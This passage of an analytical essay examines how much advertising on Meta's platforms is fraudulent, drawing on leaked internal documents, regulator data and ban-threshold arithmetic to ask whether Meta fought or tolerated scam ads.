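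A real fraudster might have made a good profit from those replies. In the call-centre records that Qurium analysed, each sign-up was worth about $70 to the marketer who supplied it. At that rate, three dozen sign-ups would be worth about $2,500, and Horwitz had planned to spend about $300 on ads. The replies would be worth less than that, because some people who send an inquiry would never sign up.

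One test can prove that such an ad can get through, but not how often. Horwitz also bought his ads through agency accounts that Meta protects from immediate removal. An early attempt without one confirmed that Meta's systems often shut down flagged ads at once, so an ordinary new advertiser would probably have had more trouble. His published figures don't show whether delivery favoured people short of money. He declined the AI-written variants, so it is unknown whether they would have passed Meta's review or drawn more replies than his own.

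## How much advertising is fraudulent, and how is it measured?

Horwitz's experiment proved that an ad for an impossible investment can run on Facebook and Instagram. To estimate how many such ads run, someone has to define fraud and choose whether to count ads, views, money or victims. Published figures vary widely, mostly because they measure different things.

### Four estimates from inside Meta

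The best-known figures come from internal Meta documents, written in 2024 and 2025, that Horwitz reported on. Other accounts often merge them, but each covers something different:

| Meta's estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 10.1% of 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion | Ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned goods and services |
| About $7 billion a year | Only "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud |
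| 15 billion a day | Times that users were shown one of these higher-risk ads |
| A third of successful scams in the United States | Scams that involved Meta's platforms, with or without an ad |

Some of the $16 billion came from advertisers who deliver what they promise. An unlicensed casino may pay its winners, and the seller of a banned product may ship it. The $7 billion is closer to fraud as the term is used here, and was about 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The other $9 billion came from gambling, banned goods, scam ads with weaker signs of fraud and, according to Meta, legitimate ads that the estimate included by mistake.

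The 15 billion figure is a count of views, not of separate ads or people. If three billion people used the platforms on a given day, each would see an average of five such ads, though personalized delivery probably gives some people many more and others none. Dividing the $7 billion by a year of these views gives a price of about $1.28 per thousand. A lower price for Meta's other ads to the same audiences would suggest that fraudsters were outbidding honest advertisers, but Horwitz reported no such price.

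The estimate that Meta's platforms are involved in a third of US scams comes from a May 2025 presentation by the company's safety staff, and it covers more than advertising. Meta estimated that users encountered 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, such as fake dating profiles and Marketplace listings, in addition to the 15 billion scam ads. A scam can also involve Meta's platforms without starting there, for instance when a fraudster finds a victim by text message and moves the conversation to WhatsApp.

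### Meta's reply

Stone, Meta's spokesman, told Reuters that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had made the estimate to check its planned spending on enforcement, and later found that the true share was lower because "many" of the ads counted were legitimate. He declined to give the corrected share. Meta told Platformer only that fraud brought in less than 10% of revenue.

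In March 2026, reporters asked David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, whether the company tracks its revenue from ads it later identifies as scams. According to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*, he did not give an amount but called the 10% figure "misleading" because some of the ads did not violate Meta's scam policies.

That must be partly right, since the estimate was designed to include gambling and banned goods. But a count based on Meta's scam policies would miss ads that cheat people without breaking those policies. In the autumn of 2024, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of what they considered scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules, and wrote that the rest "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". The examples Meta left alone included offers of 80% off a designer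 brand, fake concert tickets, and job ads from people posing as large technology companies.

The $7 billion estimate could be too high, because it may include honest advertisers who looked suspicious, or too low, because it leaves out frauds without clear warning signs. It is still a better guide to fraud than the $16 billion figure, which is the one Stone specifically objected to.

### Counting removals

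Meta's public figures are mostly counts of what it has removed. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The total rises both when Meta catches a larger share of scam ads and when fraudsters submit more of them. An ad that Meta blocked before anyone saw it counts the same as one that a million people saw.

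The 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it leaves out every scam ad that Meta missed. An ad that Meta took down on its own could also have reached people's feeds first, as GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads* (2026) points out.

Ignoring reports would even improve the percentage. Suppose Meta finds 92 scam ads itself and removes another eight after users report them. If it ignored half of those reports, it would remove only 96 ads, and the share it removed before any report would rise from 92% to almost 96%.

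Counts of removed accounts have a similar weakness because they can include dormant accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 accounts created in bulk in Pakistan, most of them dormant. Meta believes someone was probably storing them for later use, since older accounts look more trustworthy. Removing them may prevent future fraud, but it doesn't reduce the number of scams people see today. Meta also acknowledges in the report that disrupting such operations usually displaces them rather than eliminating them.

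### Counting user reports

A fall in user reports is better evidence of progress, because reports depend on what people see. Stone said in November 2025 that reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The following month, Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) put the fall at more than 50% in 15 months. A drop that large probably reflects some real improvement, but fraud need not have fallen by the same amount. Meta's target for 2025 was to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods by only a little over a quarter.

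The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to make one. The European Commission found that users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach Meta's tool for reporting illegal content, according to GeekRadar. On November 30, 2026, the Commission legally bound Meta to its promise to reduce that to two clicks within four months. Reports in Europe may then rise even if people see fewer scams.

### The missing percentage

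A more useful figure would be prevalence, the share of all ad views that go to scam ads. A platform can estimate it by asking reviewers to label a random sample of views. Meta already publishes prevalence for some other harms. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a prevalence of 0.20% to 0.21% for violent and graphic content on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026.

In March, Meta gave only the removal figures for scam ads in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and promised more comprehensive data later. The key findings of the next enforcement report did not include a prevalence figure for scam ads. Platformer noted in November 2025 that no platform publicly reports how prevalent scams are.

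To tell whether the auction favours fraud, a platform would need to know how often fraudsters enter auctions as well as the prevalence of fraud. If fraudsters placed 2% of the bids but won 4% of the views, the auction would be favouring them, whereas winning 4% of the views with 4% of the bids would show no advantage.

### What victims report in Britain and the United States

Banks and consumer agencies count victims instead of ads. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator required the 14 largest banking groups to supply data on where authorised push payment scams began. In these scams, a fraudster persuades someone to transfer money from a bank account. According to the regulator's report, *Unmasking how fraudsters target UK consumers in the digital age* (2024), 54% of cases in 2023 started on Meta's platforms, but these accounted for 18% of the money lost. Horwitz gave 54% as the share of losses,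 which is three times the regulator's figure.

The shares differ because victims usually lost less to scams that began on Meta's platforms. They lost about £525 on average, compared with nearly £4,000 for scams that began with a phone call or text message. Later British figures in PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* show a similar pattern, with scams that started online making up 66% of cases but only 32% of losses.

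The regulator's data combine ads with private messages, marketplace listings and posts from hacked accounts. They depend on what victims remember and what bank staff write down, and in 9% of cases the banks recorded no known source. They also leave out scams where the victim paid by card.

Consumer complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) link losses to advertising more directly. According to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that started on social media. More than 40% of the people who lost money said the scam began when they ordered something they had seen in an ad. Most of these buyers said the goods never arrived. Investment scams accounted for more than half of the reported losses and often began with an ad or a post.

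Real losses are probably much higher. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. Dividing the $2.1 billion by 4.8% could overstate the total, because people who lose a lot of money may be more likely to complain.

### How Google, TikTok and X compare

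The British and American data allow a rough comparison between platforms. The US losses by platform come from PPC Land, a trade publication that reported the FTC's data:

| Platform | Share of UK payment-scam cases, 2023 | Reported US losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 41%, including Marketplace | $794 million |
| WhatsApp | 5% | $425 million |
| Instagram | 8% | $234 million |
| TikTok | Included in "other platforms" | $79 million |
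| X | 3% | $66 million |
| Google Search | 2% | Not in the social media figures |

Americans reported losing ten times as much to scams on Facebook as on TikTok, but the figures don't adjust for how many people use each platform or how long they spend on it. Losses from Google ads are especially hard to estimate, because someone who found a fake shop through a search ad would probably tell the FTC that the scam began on a website. Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to scams that started on websites or apps.

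Meta's share of fraud in Singapore depends on which cases are included in the total. In February 2024, police there reported that more than 90% of social media fraud victims had been scammed through Facebook or Instagram. In the first half of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp together accounted for 37.3% of cases, according to Asia Insurance Review (2025). The second share is smaller, even though it includes WhatsApp, because the total covers every kind of platform that fraudsters used, not just social media.

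The ranking can also change quickly. The Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026) reports that scams through TikTok rose 37.8% in 2025, while cases fell on all the other platforms, including Facebook and Instagram. ScamShield's *E-Commerce Scams Situation Report (ESSR) 1H 2026* (2026) reports that Facebook had the highest losses from online shopping scams in Singapore in the first half of 2026, but Carousell, an online marketplace, had the most cases.

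Removal counts are even less useful for comparing companies. Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, and Meta had removed 134 million in 2025 by early November. Platformer took the difference as some evidence that Meta was underperforming, but Google may have received more scam ads or counted them differently.

Some of the most direct comparisons come from Meta's own research. In April 2025, its staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded that it was "easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google". The document gave no reasons. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese advertising business found that TikTok was stricter than Meta and that Google required thorough identity checks. Meta had no obvious reason to flatter its rivals, so these findings deserve some weight. They suggest that Meta has a worse problem than Google or TikTok,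 but don't show how much worse. Without similar estimates from other companies, nobody can tell whether earning about 4% of revenue from higher-risk scam ads is unusual.

### Samples of ads

Researchers can also examine ads directly. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues classified 1.8% of their Facebook sample as deceptive, while Dekker traced 0.16% of his Google sample to known malicious sites. People checked the Facebook ads by hand, whereas Dekker relied on security services' lists, so the difference doesn't prove that Google had a smaller share of bad ads.

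Other researchers look for fraud and report it. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian research centre, reports illegal content to Meta under a European Union scheme for approved organizations. It estimated that Meta removed 5.9 million ads in 2025 after its reports, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). Some of the pages behind them promoted illegal gambling. The ads had a combined reach of about 2.34 billion, or roughly 400 accounts per ad. Debunk.org cautioned against taking the combined figure at face value. Someone who saw ten of the ads would be counted ten times.

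These numbers are hard to reconcile with Meta's. If 8% of Meta's 159 million removals followed a report, that is about 12.7 million ads, and Debunk.org alone would account for nearly half of them. The two organizations probably count differently, because Debunk.org included all ads associated with the 26,255 pages that Meta took down.

A targeted search can also show how much fraudsters spend on advertising a single scam. Cavaglieri reports in *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* that the research firm Fenimore Harper found more than 250 ads for an investment scam that used fake videos of Keir Starmer, the British prime minister. The fraudsters spent more than £21,000 on the ads in one month. Such searches prove that the ads exist, but they can't show what share of advertising is fraudulent.

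The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers a much larger market, the European Union. It announced on December 3, 2026, that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of views there. Meta rejects the Commission's preliminary finding that it did too little about the risk. The view count suggests that exposure is very large, but the percentage of ad views that went to scams can't be calculated without the total number of ad views.

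### Cleaning up the search results

Many outside checks rely on Meta's Ad Library, a public, searchable database of ads on its platforms. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to look for scams. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, and its staff noted that the regulators treated these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams.

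Horwitz described how Meta's staff prepared for that test. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted apparently fraudulent ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. Within a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and on the last four days of the effort they found none. A member of Japan's governing party publicly praised the decline.

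Stone told Reuters that this was not misleading, because removing an ad from the library also removes it from Meta's platforms, so fewer scam ads in the library mean fewer for users.

Stone is right that the deletions protected people from those particular ads, but they also made the regulators' searches a poor measure of how many scam ads remained. Suppose 1,000 scam ads are running, and the regulators' searches would find 200 of them. If staff delete those 200, the number of scam ads falls by 20%, but the regulators see it fall by 100%. Meta's internal documents indicate that this effect was part of the purpose. Staff wrote of managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and of making problematic ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

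Meta then extended the method to other countries and compiled lists of keywords that regulators there might use. It also changed the library so that searches show only active ads by default, which hides the ads it has already blocked. Its software now rechecks any ad that appears in a new search. This can remove real scams, but it also means that researchers who search for fraud may change the results they are trying to measure. A random sample of the whole library would be harder for Meta to prepare for than predictable keywords.

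## Why are suspected fraudsters left in the auction?

Meta's software had flagged many of the advertisers behind scam ads as suspicious. According to Horwitz, the company bans an advertiser only when its automated systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud. Advertisers below that threshold stay in the auction, although Meta may charge them penalty bids.

Enforcement therefore works as a second optimizer. The platform decides which advertisers to admit by weighing the risk of excluding honest ones against the risk of admitting fraudulent ones, and the auction then picks the highest-scoring ad from those admitted.

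### The arithmetic of a ban threshold

The platform can ban an honest advertiser by mistake, or it can leave a fraudulent one running. Call the cost of a wrongful ban W, the cost of a missed fraudster M and the estimated probability of fraud p. A ban is a mistake only if the advertiser is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Leaving the advertiser alone is a mistake only if it is a fraudster, so that choice has an expected cost of p × M. Banning is cheaper when:

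p > W / (W + M)

A platform removes an advertiser when the estimated probability of fraud is above the ban threshold. If a wrongful ban and a missed fraudster are equally bad for the platform, the threshold is 50%. A threshold of 95% fits a platform that treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster, because 19 / (19 + 1) is 0.95.

If 1,000 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent, and the estimates are right, 900 of them are fraudsters. Meta's 95% threshold leaves all 900 in the auction to protect the other 100. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of about 91% for criminal punishment. Meta requires more certainty than that to stop selling someone advertising.

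The ratio of 19 is only inferred from the threshold. Horwitz does not explain how Meta arrived at 95%, and software that reports 95% certainty may be right more or less than 95% of the time.

### Whose losses count

The threshold depends heavily on whose losses go into W and M. Suppose the platform suspects an advertiser that wins the spot and pays $12.00 per thousand views. The advertiser could be F or an honest shop with the same ranking score. If the platform bans it, shop A takes the spot and pays $9.60, so the platform loses $2.40 either way. But if the suspect is F, the ban also saves the $3 of future revenue that F's ad was assumed to cost the platform, so the platform gains $0.60 overall.

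| Losses counted, per thousand views | Wrongful ban (W) | Missed fraudster (M) | Ban threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's only | $2.40 | $0.60 | 80% |
| The platform's and the victims' | $2.40 | $24.60 | 9% |
| Everyone's except the fraudster's | $9.60 | $27.00 | 26% |

The second row leaves out the harm that a wrongful ban does to honest advertisers. The third row adds the $9.60 of profit that the banned shop loses and the $2.40 that A makes whenever it gets the spot. The threshold is then 26%, still far below 80%.

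A platform that considered only its own revenue would set a 95% threshold for banning F if F's ad cost it about $2.53 in future revenue instead of $3. Penalty bids raise that threshold. If a penalty makes F pay $17.14, banning F costs the platform $7.54 in immediate revenue and saves it $3 in future revenue, so it would keep F even if it were certain of the fraud.

### The case for caution

A wrongful ban can hurt an advertiser more than a charge of a few dollars per thousand views. A small shop that finds most of its customers through Facebook still has to pay its rent and suppliers after the ads stop, and it may go out of business during a long appeal.

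The table is also based on the assumption that a ban removes a fraudster for as long as it removes an honest shop. But F can buy another account for $50 and carry on, while the honest shop trades under its own name and loses its followers and reviews. If F returns so quickly that a ban prevents only a tenth of the harm, the threshold in the last row rises from 26% to 78%. A high threshold can therefore be reasonable even for a platform that cares about everyone's losses, if its bans are easy to evade. However, a 95% threshold would be justified in this example only if a ban prevented less than 2% of the harm.

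Platforms do make such mistakes. *Meta mayhem*, by the British consumer organization Which?, describes how Meta repeatedly threatened to close, and then suspended, a Facebook group that Which? runs to warn people about scams. Meta restored the group after Which? spent three days urgently contacting its press office. Meta explained that both software and human reviewers can misread posts about fraud prevention. A shop with no contacts in the press office would probably have waited longer.

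A platform can also catch more fraudsters without lowering the threshold, by gathering better evidence about each one. Meta was cutting back on this work in 2023. According to a planning document for that year, the company had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Managers also told safety staff to limit their use of Meta's computers and merely "keep the lights on", because virtual reality and AI had priority. Stone says Meta has since increased the number of staff working on scam ads.

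### Eight flags or 500 strikes

Meta also counts violations. According to a 2024 document that Horwitz reviewed, a small advertiser had to receive at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it. According to other documents, some "High Value Accounts", which spend more, could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down.

Whether an eight-flag limit is too lenient depends on how reliable each flag is. Suppose one advertiser in 20 is a fraudster, and fraudsters are twice as likely as honest advertisers to receive each flag. The odds of fraud start at 1 to 19 and double with each flag, so the probability of fraud after eight flags is about 93%. If fraudsters were ten times as likely to receive each flag, three flags would raise the probability above 95%. An eight-flag limit therefore makes sense for weak warning signs, but it is very lenient if a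 human reviewer has confirmed each case.

It is fair to give large advertisers a higher limit, because a company that runs a hundred times as many ads will receive about a hundred times as many mistaken flags. A fixed limit of eight would eventually ban every big brand. Counting flags per ad would solve this. Horwitz does not report how many ads the High Value Accounts ran or whether all 500 strikes were for fraud, so the two limits are not directly comparable.

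An advertiser's size alone is a poor reason to demand more certainty before removing it, because a large advertiser that turns out to be fraudulent also does more harm. In the formula, size raises W and M together, so the threshold stays the same. Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

In 2025 a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams that week. Reuters checked five accounts from one of these reports and found two still live more than six months later. Meta took those two down after Reuters pointed them out.

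### The revenue guardrail

Besides the threshold that limits whom the enforcement team may ban, a revenue guardrail limits how much income the company may lose through enforcement, however strong the evidence. In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that might cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge wrote, "Let's be cautious", and noted that revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake counted toward the limit, as well as revenue lost from scams.

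Stone told Reuters that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager's message suggests the team was at least expected to stay within it. In May 2026, Santa Clara County, California, sued Meta over these guardrails, among other things. The complaint cites the leaked documents, according to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026), so it is not independent evidence that the limit was binding.

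Whether a $135 million limit is tight depends on how Meta counts the cost of a ban. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from higher-risk scam ads. If it counted all the revenue from a banned advertiser as lost, the team could have removed at most 4% of that. But other ads fill the empty spots. In the example, banning F loses $12.00 but A's ad recovers $9.60, so the net loss is 20%. At that rate, the team could remove $675 million in scam ads, or 19% of the total, before net losses reached $135 million. The limit applied to one team, and presumably to new measures on top of existing enforcement.

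In October 2024 Meta executives presented Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate approach to scams, which concentrated on countries where they expected regulators to act soon. After the meeting, they set targets for reducing the share of revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. Meta had estimated this share at 10.1% for 2024, and the targets were 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. A 2025 document records a concern that an abrupt fall in this revenue could upset the company's business projections.

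Because the targets are shares of a growing total, the amount of money involved might hardly fall. The table supposes that Meta's revenue grows by 20% a year and that each target applies to the whole year:

| Year | Share from scams and banned goods | Total revenue | Revenue from scams and banned goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.1% (estimate) | $164.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | 7.3% | $197 billion | $14.4 billion |
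| 2026 | 6.0% | $237 billion | $14.2 billion |
| 2027 | 5.8% | $284 billion | $16.5 billion |

At that growth rate, Meta could meet every target and still earn about as much from these ads in 2027 as in 2024. If growth were slower, meeting the targets would reduce that revenue. Meta says the 10.1% starting point is too high.

### Protected accounts in China

Enforcement was most lenient in China, where the government blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these advertisers rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham reported that Meta attributed about 19% of that revenue, more than $3 billion, to ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Staff believed China was the source of roughly a quarter of all such ads on Meta's platforms worldwide.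 The fraud came mostly from small and medium-sized businesses, not from the two biggest Chinese advertisers, the online retailers Shein and Temu.

Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies, known as resellers, and pays them a commission of about 10%. The resellers let smaller agencies use their accounts, and those agencies find the advertisers. Meta may therefore not know which agency placed an ad or which business paid for it.

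The resellers' accounts also have a protection that Meta calls "mistake prevention". Meta often takes down an ordinary account's ad as soon as software flags it, but a flagged ad from a protected account keeps running until a person has reviewed it, which can take days or never happen. Staff wrote that the delay was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

Leaving flagged advertisers in the auction until they are reviewed is meant to spare honest ones from the software's mistakes, but users lose money to the fraudulent ones while the review is pending. If F's ad gets a million views in two weeks and the review takes three days, about 86 people lose a total of $5,100 during the review. If shop A's ads got the same number of views, pausing them for three days would cost A about $500 in profit. Leaving aside the platform's revenue, pausing flagged ads is the better rule if more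 than one in 11 flagged advertisers is a fraudster.

Agencies sell this kind of protection. Yinolink, one of Meta's official partners, promised customers on its website an "80% lower chance of suspension" than with other agents.

Propellerfish, the London consultancy whose work for Meta found TikTok to be stricter, also studied how banned ads got through. After one consultant posed as a customer, the firm concluded that buying an account was "trivially easy" and that many accounts were fake or stolen. Chinese technology companies sold tools that disguised fraudulent ads as harmless ones, and advertisers used AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for proof of identity. Specialists ran the campaigns, often with money from informal lenders such as loan sharks. The Chinese authorities generally left them alone because the victims lived abroad. Propellerfish also warned that "Meta's own behaviour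 and policies" encouraged corruption in this market.

### The crackdown and its reversal

In April 2024 staff told the leaders of Meta's safety operations that the company needed to invest heavily to reduce the harm from China. Meta set up a dedicated anti-fraud team, and in the second half of the year the share of its Chinese revenue that came from banned ads fell from 19% to 9%.

Late that year, Meta asked the team to pause its work. An internal document gave the reason as an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. It also lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese agencies, which it had imposed in 2023 because of the harm they caused. The newly approved agencies were soon placing ads at a rate of $240 million a year, and Meta found that half of this advertising broke its rules. Stone said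 Meta brought the freeze back in late 2024.

In February 2025 Meta's managers dropped the goal of making Chinese ads as clean as those from the rest of the world and decided instead to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Meta began paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many banned ads, but by mid-2025 banned ads again made up about 16% of its revenue from China.

In an exchange that May, staff discussed 800 accounts that they had found to have produced $28 million of banned advertising in a single month. Protected accounts made up more than three-quarters of the spending. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners responsible, another answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing only the accounts that human reviewers had found to be running banned ads almost exclusively. These brought in $2.8 million a month,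 a tenth of the total, and the team still wanted to check first that colleagues responsible for ad growth did not object.

Stone told Reuters that Meta had always meant the China team to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. He said Zuckerberg's instruction was to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. Meta dropped the comparison with other countries, he said, as part of a focus on the most serious harms worldwide. He added that the May figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts. He also said Meta's software had blocked or removed 46 million ads from Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before anyone saw them.

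### What the fall and the rise can establish

The share of banned ads fell when Meta tried harder and rose after it stopped, which is better evidence that its efforts made the difference than a fall alone would be. An outside event would have had to lower the share at the right moment and raise it again a few months later. Scams on Meta's platforms decline worldwide during China's week-long October holiday, but a single week is too short to explain most of the fall.

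A drop in honest advertising could also have raised the share. In 2024 Shein and Temu together spent about $17 million a day, roughly a third of Meta's revenue from China. If both had stopped advertising and the amount of banned advertising had stayed the same, the share would have risen from 9% to just under 14%. That is still below 16%, so banned advertising very probably grew.

How much of the rise came from disbanding the team is less certain. Meta lifted the freeze on agencies at about the same time, and fraudsters might have found ways around the team's methods anyway. In May 2025 staff expected advertisers to move to other accounts after a round of closures, and predicted that "the revenue will return". The percentages also combine scams with gambling, pornography and other banned content, so fraud alone may have fallen by more than half or by less.

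The record is good evidence that Meta could have kept much more of this advertising off its platforms, at least for several months at a time. If Chinese revenue had stayed at its 2024 level, cutting the share that came from banned ads by ten percentage points would have cost Meta about $1.8 billion a year, not counting revenue from any replacement ads. That is 1.1% of Meta's total revenue, more than seven times the share in the guardrail.

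Some of the same weaknesses appear to remain. In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* linked GatherOne, one of Meta's Chinese resellers, to 210 Facebook pages that had run about 30,800 ads in the European Union for face-swapping and other AI apps. Some of the apps could produce fake nude images of real women. Meta removed ads from 179 of the pages for breaking its rules on sexual content, but at least two dozen pages continued to advertise afterwards. GatherOne had received four awards at a Meta event that January. After the report came out, GatherOne stopped accepting new advertisers of such apps, and Meta said it takes "aggressive steps" against them.

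In September 2026, Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that at least 5,909 of the ads promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. The nudifier ads broke a different rule from the one against fraud, but they ran through the same reseller system. A high ban threshold does not explain the 5,909 ads well, because Meta already had the names of the websites or publishers they promoted.

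In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had also failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments.

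## Is it fair to say that this happens without intent?

After four annual risk assessments, Meta knows that fraudsters use its ad system. But a company can know about a harm without wanting it, and people who say that the harm happens "without intent" may mean different things. Four states are worth telling apart:

| State | What it means | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen | Nobody at the company expected the system to favour fraud | Design records that never mention fraud, and surprise when staff find it |
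| Fought | The company knows and tries to stop it | Measures that reduce fraud even though they cost revenue |
| Tolerated | The company knows and holds back to protect revenue | Managers who reject or reverse a measure that works, and give revenue as the reason |
| Sought | The company wants fraudulent ads and acts to get more of them | Staff who recruit known fraudsters or improve their ads, or targets for raising revenue from fraud |

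One company can be in several of these states at once, because different employees make different decisions. A safety team may be fighting fraud while its managers limit how much revenue the team can give up to do so.

### How long the effect was unforeseen

An engineer could have written the ranking formula without thinking about fraud. F beats shop A under that formula because cheating leaves a larger margin than honest selling. Nothing in the platforms' published rules or the leaked documents suggests that anyone chose the formula to attract fraudsters.

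Ignorance can explain only the early years, though. In 2010 Animesh and colleagues published evidence that ranking by bid alone favoured worse sellers where buyers could not judge quality. By 2018 buyers had told Facebook about misleading ads, and by 2022 Meta's staff had given scam ads a severity rating. Staff also described how personalization sends more scam ads to people who click on them.

Newer tools can still produce results that nobody foresaw. Perhaps nobody at Meta wanted its AI to add the words "proven system" to Horwitz's get-rich-quick ad. But Reuters has published that result, so Meta could not call it unforeseen if it happened again.

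### Meta's case that it fights fraud

Some of the best evidence in Meta's favour comes from the leaked documents its critics quote. In 2024 staff wrote of "large goals to reduce ad scams in 2025", by as much as half in certain markets, and managers congratulated employees who had reduced scams, according to the Reuters reports republished by The Pulitzer Prizes. These messages were internal, so they were probably not written for publicity.

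Fighting fraud has also cost Meta money. In filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the company has told investors that its efforts against illicit advertising "adversely affect our revenue" and that the future effect may be material. Misleading investors in such a filing is illegal, so the statement is more credible than a press release, but it doesn't show how much revenue Meta gave up. Penalty bids also slightly reduced revenue in Meta's tests.

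Stone, Meta's spokesman, argues that the company has no reason to want scam ads, because users and legitimate advertisers dislike them. He lists more than 159 million removals and several new protections, including warnings about suspicious friend requests (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). A company that wanted to ignore fraud would also have had little reason to estimate its earnings from it.

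Some of Meta's goals were modest, however. In 2023, it was dismissing an estimated 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages and hoped to cut that to no more than 75%.

### Scam revenue and the expected fine

The clearest evidence of toleration is a document from November 2024. In it, Meta's staff noted that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", such as ads falsely claiming to represent a brand or a public figure. They wrote that this revenue almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". In another document, staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion.

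At that rate, Meta would earn $1 billion from these ads in about 52 days. Removing them would cost Meta less than the revenue they bring in, because other ads would replace most of it. In the example, banning F costs the platform only 20% of what F was paying. If the same were true of all $7 billion a year, removing the ads would cost Meta $1.4 billion a year, which is still more than a single $1 billion fine, but by much less than the full $7 billion would suggest.

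The staff's estimate of the fines may also have been too low. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all US states that it designed its platforms to addict children. In October a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay the state $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled consumers about the privacy of their data. Neither case concerned scam ads, but $25 billion is more than three years of Meta's revenue from the higher-risk ones.

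A company can compare its revenue with a possible fine without having decided to break the law. Finance and legal staff routinely estimate such risks, and investors expect them to. The decision described in the November document matters more. According to Horwitz's account of the document, Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation, instead of voluntarily vetting advertisers more thoroughly.

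Stone denied that Meta acts only when forced or has a policy of doing so. Horwitz does not name the document's author or the leaders involved, so an employee may have summarized a more complicated discussion too bluntly. Meta also took some steps that no regulator is known to have demanded, such as the China team's crackdown.

Other records support the document's account. The revenue guardrail limited how much revenue Meta could lose to enforcement, and an employee ruled out punishing Chinese partners because "the revenue impact is too high". Concern for honest advertisers could explain a high ban threshold, but not sparing partners because of the money they bring in. "Tolerated" best describes how Meta treated at least part of the fraud on its platforms.

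### Whether Meta sought fraud

A company that sought fraud would object if honest advertisers replaced the fraudulent ones and paid the same prices. Nothing published so far suggests that Meta would object. It set internal targets to reduce the share of its revenue that came from scams and banned goods, though it planned to do so slowly.

The closest allegation comes from Santa Clara County, California, which sued Meta in May 2026. According to Quartz (2026), the county alleges that Meta can adjust the flow of scam ads to smooth its earnings or reach specific revenue targets. The county makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. The claim is also that Meta *can* do this, which is weaker than saying that it has.

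If Meta set penalty bids at whatever level earned the most, it would be using them to seek revenue from fraud, because it would be relying on fraudsters to stay and pay. Revenue fell during Meta's tests, which suggests that it did not set the bids this way.

### When Google's staff helped the advertisers

Investigators found a more active role in an older case. In 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million for letting Canadian online pharmacies advertise prescription drugs to Americans. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales* explains that importing such drugs into the United States is almost always illegal. The pharmacies were not necessarily fraudulent advertisers, because customers might receive the drugs they had ordered. But the case depended on what Google knew about unlawful ads and what it did with that knowledge.

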